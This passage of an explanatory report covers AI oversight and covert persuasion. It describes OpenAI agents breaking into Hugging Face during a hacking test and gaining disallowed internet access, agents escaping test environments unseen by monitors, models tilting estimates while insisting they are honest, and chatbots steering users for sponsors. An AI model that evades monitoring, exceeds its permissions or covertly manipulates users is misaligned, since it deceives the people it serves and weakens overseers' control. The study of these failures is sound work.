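OpenAI kept the agents' reasoning but had no system monitoring it as they worked. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. OpenAI later concluded that its newer monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have come about nine days before OpenAI noticed the activity, early enough to prevent the break-in.

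This is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight, about a system it built later. It is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert helps only if people act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent use an earlier message board and get disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and its improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

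Suspicious network activity during a test of hacking skills is easy to mistake for part of the test, because it may be exactly what the testers asked for. The agents' reasoning could have shown whether they were solving the assigned problem or looking for a way around it, though the staff on duty might not have read it. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

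According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany said the incident had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replied that monitoring of the agents' reasoning was not running, so it had not failed. He is right about this incident, but his reply does not show that monitoring would work on a model that writes less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* makes the same qualification. Less than two months after the break-in, OpenAI released Astra, whose reasoning is less useful to monitors.

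Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since increased its scrutiny of agents' chains of thought, tools and actions. By October, the company no longer relied on text alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes on activations as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, another agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

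### Who is responsible

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability at the expense of scrutability. They describe the summer of 2026 as the time when AI "turned guilty", and they list other cases besides Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke into several companies.

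Opaque reasoning can make it harder for courts to assign responsibility. Courts often have to decide what someone knew or intended, because the same act can be a crime or an accident. A court cannot fine or imprison a model, but evidence about the model's reasoning can affect the responsibility of the people who built or deployed it. If the loan chatbot's reasoning begins with the bank's instruction, an investigator has good reason to look at the bank. If the reasoning contains only an arithmetic mistake, the investigator should look at the developer and at whoever decided that the system needed no checks.

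If liability depends on what a company knew, opacity can also protect the company and give it a reason to prefer not to know what its models are planning. A developer will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in if its systems recorded the model planning it, but may be able to say truthfully that it had no warning if the model wrote nothing.

A legislature could remove that advantage by making a company liable for harm whether or not it was careless, as some countries do for defective products. Responsibility would then not depend on reading anyone's reasoning. This is a strong reply to the claim that accountability always needs insight, but where a bank and a developer both contributed to bad advice, a court still has to divide the loss between them. Both companies could also pay compensation without learning how to prevent the next case.

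Secrecy makes the problem worse when a government uses the system. A Lawfare review of work by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box", in which secretive national security agencies use AI that is hard to understand. Government lawyers may struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a private contractor trained it, and this can make it hard to judge whether an operation is legal. Congress then finds it harder to check the executive.

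Investigators can only request records that someone has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and deployers should keep for investigators, and treats chains of thought as useful evidence of an incident's causes. If a bank deleted its chatbot's reasoning after each conversation, a borrower who complained a year later would have only the chatbot's answer.

### How long the insight will last

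AISI's *Loss of Oversight* examines whether overseers will keep the insight they now have. It draws on published research and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's activations, chain of thought, actions and communication with other AI systems. The Hugging Face investigators had access to the last three.

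AISI identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse and concluded that the current foundations of oversight are likely to weaken unless developers intervene. For example, models might do more of their reasoning internally or get better at recognising tests. These changes can reinforce each other. If a model recognises a test and can also reason without writing the steps down, overseers would lose evidence from both its behaviour and its text.

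The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm. An overseer can use software to block a suspicious action, undo it or make the model try again. If such controls worked reliably, a developer could tolerate a good deal of opacity about why an agent had tried something harmful. The evidence so far is mixed. Monitors that read actions caught nearly all of Astra's simulated sabotage but missed many of Claude Mythos 5.2's escapes from the weakest test environment. A chatbot that gives loan advice may take no separate action to block, because the harmful act is the answer itself.

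They also disagreed about whether traps set to reveal bad behaviour before release provide meaningful evidence, and whether a model that learns in training to be open about its reasoning will stay open in use. Both disputes are about whether behaviour in tested situations carries over to untested ones, so more tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle them.

AISI warned that some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers measure and report changes in these properties, design systems that preserve existing ways of overseeing them, and invest in newer methods in case the current ones fail.

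## What covert persuasion is, and how hidden reasoning helps it

Covert persuasion by a chatbot is harder to detect than a computer break-in, which leaves logs and a victim who eventually notices. When a chatbot steers a customer towards one loan or hotel, the only trace is an ordinary-looking answer, and the customer may be happy with it. It is also hard to say when such steering is wrong, since people influence each other's choices all the time and often welcome it.

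### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief.

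The bank's chatbot persuades rationally if it points out that loan B costs $120 less a month than loan A. It deceives if it falsely claims that loan A is no longer available. It can also manipulate without saying anything false, by repeatedly bringing up the borrower's fear of missed payments until the borrower stops thinking about total interest.

These definitions concern an output's likely effect on its reader, so they apply even if a language model has no intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client in the same conversation.

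Covert persuasion is influence on a person's beliefs or choices where the aim, means or source of the influence is hidden from that person. It overlaps with manipulation but is not the same. A sales pitch containing only true and relevant facts is covert if the customer takes it for impartial advice. A guilt trip may be manipulative even though its target knows what is going on.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

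Some philosophers would not call the guilt trip manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. On this view, people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account, so the decision remains their own. If they don't know, they may act for someone else's reasons while believing the reasons are theirs.

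Robert Noggle argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation need not be hidden, since people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers have replied that only the manipulator's intention needs to be hidden. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the intention. Noggle's own theory is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or, in the case of nagging, giving in against one's better judgement.

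Ordinary usage supports Noggle's view. Hidden cases still deserve separate treatment, because a borrower who has never heard of an instruction can't resist it the way a parent can recognise nagging and refuse.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes an algorithm that tests page designs and keeps whichever sells most. The winning design could include tricks that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could say that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense, or blame a careless designer. Michael Klenk's theory applies more directly. He holds that manipulators disregard whether their methods reveal to people any reason to do what the manipulator wants, and an algorithm that selects designs only by sales does not take such reasons into account.

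### Aim, means and source

The aim is the outcome that the influence promotes, such as filling a sponsor's hotel rooms. Someone usually chose that outcome, but training can also make a model consistently favor one that nobody chose.

The means is how a chatbot influences the user, such as by selecting facts, flattering them or exploiting their personal details. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) classifies manipulative chatbot designs, including one in which the model infers a user's beliefs over a long conversation without the user realising it. El-Sayed and colleagues, however, rank personalisation as the least risky of their six mechanisms, since there is nothing wrong with telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster. It becomes dangerous when a model combines it with other tactics, for example by working out that someone is anxious and then frightening them.

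The source is who or what is speaking. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a model that pretended to be a visually impaired human to get someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out.

The four layers of a model's output differ in what they would reveal:

| Hidden thing | Activations | Raw chain of thought | Reasoning summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: a sponsor's instruction | Probably, to a specialist | If the model writes about it | If the summariser keeps it | Rarely |
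| Means: a fact left out | Possibly | If the model considered the fact first | Seldom | No |
| Means: flattery | Possibly | Sometimes, as a plan | Seldom | Yes, though readers may not recognise it |
| Means: personal details | Possibly, as an inferred trait | If the model mentions them | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Source: a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it says so |

A sponsor's instruction is easiest to find in the system prompt, outside these layers. A label is enough to disclose the source.

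*Loyalty Capture* (2026) gives an example in which a model's raw reasoning reveals a possible aim. The model had to advise a company on whether to end a research programme. In its reasoning, it noted that the chief executive's bonus depended on an operating income of $9.8 million, that the forecast was $30,000 short and that ending the programme would save $75,000. The recipient of the advice did not see this reasoning, but anyone who had read it would at least have known to ask about the bonus. *Loyalty Capture* cautions that acting on such an incentive is different from recognising a conflict of interest and concealing it, and models sometimes mentioned the bonus openly as a business reason.

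### An assistant that favours one hotel chain

Suppose a travel company's system prompt reads "Where several hotels suit the guest, recommend Alder" (an invented chain). The assistant recommends an Alder hotel, citing its location and breakfast, which are both good. This may be a respectable way to persuade, but the aim of promoting Alder is hidden from the guest. Whether this is also deception depends on whether the company may let guests assume that the advice is impartial.

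ChatGPT now shows ads on its free and low-cost tiers, and Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined who sees them in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. Even an ad that users would recognise can persuade them covertly if a model passes on its influence without showing the ad. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. A doctor who received only the recommendation would not know that an ad had contributed to it.

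Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding about thirty tokens to a request removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. But users have to suspect something before they take this precaution.

A sponsor's influence need not appear in the recommending model's instructions either. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping assistant in which the sponsorship affected only the questions it asked the customer. If Alder has unusually good pools, the assistant can ask whether the guest likes swimming and never ask about noise. The model that makes the final choice is given no information about the sponsor and may reason honestly from the guest's answers, so its chain of thought would show no sign of the sponsor's influence.

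*AdSteer* (2026) describes software that alters a model's activations while it writes, so that brand names fit naturally into the answer. The method scored well on engagement and user satisfaction. Requiring companies to publish their system prompts would not reveal this method, because it uses no written instructions. An inspector would need to examine the software that runs the model.

### An assistant that learned to agree

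Another assistant has no sponsor, but it tends to endorse whatever a user is leaning towards because people gave higher scores during training to answers they found agreeable. When a guest mentions an expensive resort, the assistant says it is an excellent choice. No document contains an instruction to flatter, and the assistant may write nothing about wanting approval.

This is covert persuasion if an aim can come from training, but not if somebody must intend the particular influence. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) focuses instead on the developer's conflict of interest. Users in long conversations cannot reliably tell which answers serve them and which serve the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. The paper treats this as a conflict even where no harm results, much as a lawyer can have a conflict of interest in a case that the client wins. Correcting one flattering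 habit would not remove the conflict, because the developer would still profit from engagement when making later decisions about the model.

Models can also favour a position of their own. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on subjects from public policy to software design. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through.

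Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the side the model had chosen, and 16% of the time when the user agreed with the model. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. The models differed widely. On public policy, three mostly followed the user, two usually declined to reach a verdict, and Grok 4.6 argued for its own side.

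An adviser can criticise a plan without hiding anything, and many users would take the criticism as the model's opinion without being told. The gap between 46% and 16% is better evidence of a hidden tilt, because no user sees the reply that someone with the opposite leaning would have received. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which left little or no chain of thought to read. In one open-weight model that almost always followed the user on policy questions, a probe on the activations still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

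These "positions" are only the choices models made when forced to choose, and other models scored them. The questions also used one English wording per situation, so different phrasing could change the percentages.

### An assistant that openly argues a side

A borrower who asks for the best case for loan B is asking for a one-sided answer. Pradhan and colleagues found that all six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had chosen. Answering such a request isn't covert persuasion, because the user set the aim, but it could still become manipulative in Noggle's sense if the model relied heavily on guilt or fear.

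In this setting, the model presented the assigned view as its own in 99% of replies, including views it had rejected when it had to choose. A phrase like "I believe" is therefore poor evidence of what a model would recommend without an assigned view. A useful disclosure would state who set the model's aim.

### An assistant that leaves something out for brevity

Every short answer omits relevant facts. An assistant that doesn't mention that an Alder hotel has no lift may just be keeping to three sentences, though the omission still harms a guest who uses a wheelchair. El-Sayed and colleagues list selective omission as a means of manipulation, but nobody can tell it apart from ordinary brevity by reading one answer.

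If the raw chain of thought contained "no lift, but keep this short" or "no lift, don't mention it", it might show whether the assistant left out the drawback to be brief or to hide it. Otherwise an investigator has to look for a pattern in what the assistant omits. An assistant that drops 30% of drawbacks for every hotel is being brief, but one that drops 50% of Alder's drawbacks and 10% of its competitors' is promoting Alder, whatever its reasoning contains. Such a pattern could be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition even if nobody had planned it.

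### How opacity helps

A hotel guest who knows that the concierge earns a commission can discount the advice, compare prices or ask someone else. Nothing prompts a guest who doesn't know about the commission to do this. If the concierge is a language model, withholding its chain of thought removes a text that might have named who pays the commission, and publishing an unfaithful one could falsely reassure the guest.

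Reading the reply rarely reveals covert persuasion, because many answers to an ordinary question are defensible. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used questions of this kind, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. They told the model that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. In one run, the good cause needed a figure below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million by revising its assumptions about spots per giraffe, while repeatedly insisting that it was giving an honest estimate.

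Each revision was plausible, and Betley and colleagues could detect bias only across many runs. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 90% of runs, and GPT-5.6 in 58%. The bet is artificial, and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the figures are not a fair ranking of developers. In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was thinking of investing in another AI company.

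Seeing more of the reasoning did not necessarily make the bet's influence easier to detect. Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning usually contained claims that the estimate was honest and almost never mentioned the bet's influence. The summaries were more revealing, partly because they sometimes left out these claims. By contrast, Qwen models often wrote that they should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

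The privacy of chatbot conversations removes another check on persuasion. Thousands of people see the same television advert, so a competitor or journalist can complain about it. A chatbot's advice usually reaches one person, who doesn't see what the next guest is told. Even if two guests compared notes, they could attribute any differences to their budgets. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a model can adjust its approach as the user responds, and can influence the user over a long conversation in steps too small to notice.

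### Finding a two-point shift

A regulator who cannot see an assistant's aim has to infer it from many recommendations. Suppose two hotels are equally suitable, and an unbiased assistant would recommend one of them, Alder, 50% of the time, while a sponsored assistant recommends it 52% of the time. If a million guests book and all follow the advice, Alder gains 20,000 guests, though hardly anyone has received advice they could object to.

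To test for this, the regulator compares conversations with the sponsored assistant against conversations with an unsponsored version. A common standard is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two shares, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

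*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For a shift from 50% to 52%:

*n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2496) / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800*

The regulator therefore needs about 19,600 conversations in total and still has a one-in-five chance of missing the bias. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small shifts are disproportionately hard to find:

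| Share recommending the sponsor's product | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | about 39,200 |
| 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 |
| 35% to 47.6%, as with the drug ad | about 240 |

A regulator could probably use a program to hold 19,600 short conversations without great expense, but finding a fair comparison is harder. Only the travel company can supply the same assistant without the instruction. If the regulator uses a competitor's assistant instead, a two-point difference might just reflect cheaper rooms. The company could also favour Alder only for business travellers, and a regulator who checked ten types of guest separately would need ten times as many conversations.

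A disclosed instruction to recommend Alder would show that the company had asked for the bias. It would not show how well the model followed the instruction, but the regulator would then know to require the company to compare the model's recommendations with and without it. A guest, who may book five hotels in a year, could never find the bias by counting recommendations.

### Influence without opacity, and bias without an aim

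Persuasion can work openly. Labelled advertisements sell products, and people can find an argument convincing even when they know who paid for it. Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose their positions, but expect the models to influence people even then. Opacity matters because it takes away people's chance to discount the advice, complain about it or hold someone responsible. A guest who learns of the sponsorship may still choose Alder, but will have had a reason to look at the alternatives.

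A harder problem is bias that the model never represents as an aim. Suppose the training text happened to contain many enthusiastic reviews of Alder. The model might then give Alder's name a slightly higher probability whenever a guest asked for a hotel. A company could disclose the system prompt, the whole chain of thought and every activation without revealing a plan to favour Alder, because no such plan would exist.

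Researchers can find internal representations of some biases. When Pradhan and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the pattern linked to its own side, the advice reversed in two of the three open-weight models. But deleting that pattern changed nothing, possibly because the network stores the information in several places. Their probe may also have picked up something broader than the model's position. Researchers can therefore find a pattern linked to a bias without finding everything that causes it.

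Where there is no such pattern, the regulator has to measure behaviour, which is much easier with access to the model. If a model answers immediately, anyone with its weights can compute the probability that its next token begins the name "Alder", instead of estimating it from thousands of replies. Two forward passes, one for each version of the prompt, would be enough to see a difference between 50% and 52%. The regulator would still have to repeat this for many kinds of question. If the model reasons at length before answering, the regulator would also have to sample many replies, because the recommendation can depend on what the model happens to write while reasoning.

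## Experiments on hidden influence and on disclosure

A regulator can find a bias by counting an assistant's recommendations, but measuring how much the bias changes what people believe or buy requires experiments with human participants. Many of the largest such experiments cover a simpler case, in which a model argues for one side of a political question.

### How far a conversation moves people

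*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with two versions of GPT were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

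The researchers also tested what made a model more persuasive. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Another method used a second model to score at least 12 draft replies at each turn and send the most promising one. This raised a small open-weight model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points.

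Hackenburg's team found that personal information about the user added less than half a point, and none of the three ways they tried of supplying it added more than one point. A debate experiment led by Francesco Salvi, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, had found a clearer benefit, with GPT-4 arguing most effectively when it had details such as its opponent's age and politics.

In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, and 78% of the time with other strategies. The errors were probably a by-product of these methods rather than the reason they persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to invent facts, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive.

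Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, most of whom competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
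| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

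These effects fade, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reported changes that lasted two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

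A model that has not been instructed to steer users may have much less influence. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a steered model moved 3.5 points towards its position. The researchers detected no effect when the same models were not steered.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the assistant was meant to help. A second earned points for steering the user to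 a particular harmful option, and a third had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to write an effective instruction.

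In the financial problems, 13.2% of participants mentioned, without being asked, signs that the second assistant had an ulterior motive, and 28.9% did so for the third. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% did. Others may have had suspicions they did not mention. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so participants had no money at stake and little information besides the descriptions and the assistant's advice.

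Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more realistic choice by asking 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book that they expected to receive. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

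| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

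The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most participants scored zero, because only 22.3% noticed any bias in the chatbot told to persuade, and 14.6% in the one that also hid its aim. Those who became suspicious usually identified the promoted books correctly, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all.

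The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but sponsored sales rose most in conversations where the chatbots added caveats about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. Hiding its aim made the chatbot less effective because it had to give up some of its most useful techniques. Salvi and colleagues ran the last two conditions in the table about two weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two sets are slightly less reliable than comparisons within each set.

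Learning which books were sponsored also did little to change participants' choices. At first, about a third of participants in every group kept their book instead of taking a dollar. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Books are cheap, though, and a borrower who learned that a bank had steered them to a more expensive loan might react more strongly.

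Customer ratings may not reveal hidden ads in chatbot replies. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a study by Tang and others in which 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised ads in the replies and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them.

### Biased writing suggestions

An assistant can also influence people through the words it suggests. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

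Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the position the AI's suggestions favoured, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and votes for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text.

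*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants felt in control because they accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented, and had no similar way to notice good arguments that never appeared.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The team reviewed each reply before posting it, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Some accounts presented their owner as a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on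 Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

According to a draft of the findings reported by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often readers marked their view as changed. The draft also stated that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, though this is weak evidence that nobody suspected it. The researchers decided not to publish, so there is no finished paper in which other scientists can check how the AI and human comments were compared.

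The forum's moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. Nobody had asked the forum's users for consent, and its rules required people to disclose AI-generated posts. The researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

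The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the researchers defended the study as crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules", because the topic was so important to society. They had a scientific reason not to tell participants, because people who know that a bot is trying to persuade them may behave differently. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. Researchers can also get consent to a study without revealing its exact aim.

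### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 American voters, who knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which participants used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

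Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page, it mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But people who did encounter it moved by only about 0.09 points. A typical mention was also short, at 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

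Timing probably exaggerates the gap, because people rated their opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden mention. Hidden mentions seemed to have a larger effect on people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, but it was still less than half the effect of the open conversation.

Users did notice something, as those with the biased version rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it and used it about as much as the others. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which would make the bias easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about baseball.

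This is good evidence that a chatbot would struggle to change many votes secretly through passing remarks. It is less reassuring about chatbots run by banks or travel companies, because their customers raise the subject themselves. A customer who asks which loan to take is about to make a decision and gives the chatbot a chance to influence it. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study were in a similar position, and even the chatbot that hid its aim raised sponsored choices to about twice the level expected by chance.

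### Developers' tests and chatbot advertising

Some developers test their own models for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a covert aim, such as promoting a risky investment fund or a particular food supplement. In one condition, researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of aim but instructed it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

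On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Another model judged the policy conversations and found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, most often appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. It found such tactics in 8.8% of replies when Gemini was given only the aim, so telling a model to promote something can lead to some manipulation that nobody requested.

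Using such tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so a developer cannot judge the danger just by counting them. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so tests on Americans may not protect Indian users. Because the control group read one-sided cards, the experiment measured how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading biased material. Measuring the full effect of the bias would have required a group that received impartial advice.

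Google introduced ads in AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. An ad displayed beside an answer is closest to Salvi and colleagues' chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which had little effect on choices. The effect was larger when the sponsor's interest shaped the advice itself. Models can give such advice. In an experiment by Wu and others, cited in *Just Ask for a Table*, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction to favour it.

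### Does disclosure protect people?

Disclosure can reveal who wrote a message, what the writer wants or who paid for it, and each of these facts may have a different effect on people.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether disclosing a message's source changes how persuasive it is. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label.

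*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings in two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to a model that would argue against their political views, some participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In the second study, another group read the same warning and was also told which side the model would take.

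In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of the 2,144 American participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed.

| What people learned | Detection | Trust | Belief or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
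| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | 94.6% believed the label | No change in how accurate the message seemed | No significant change |
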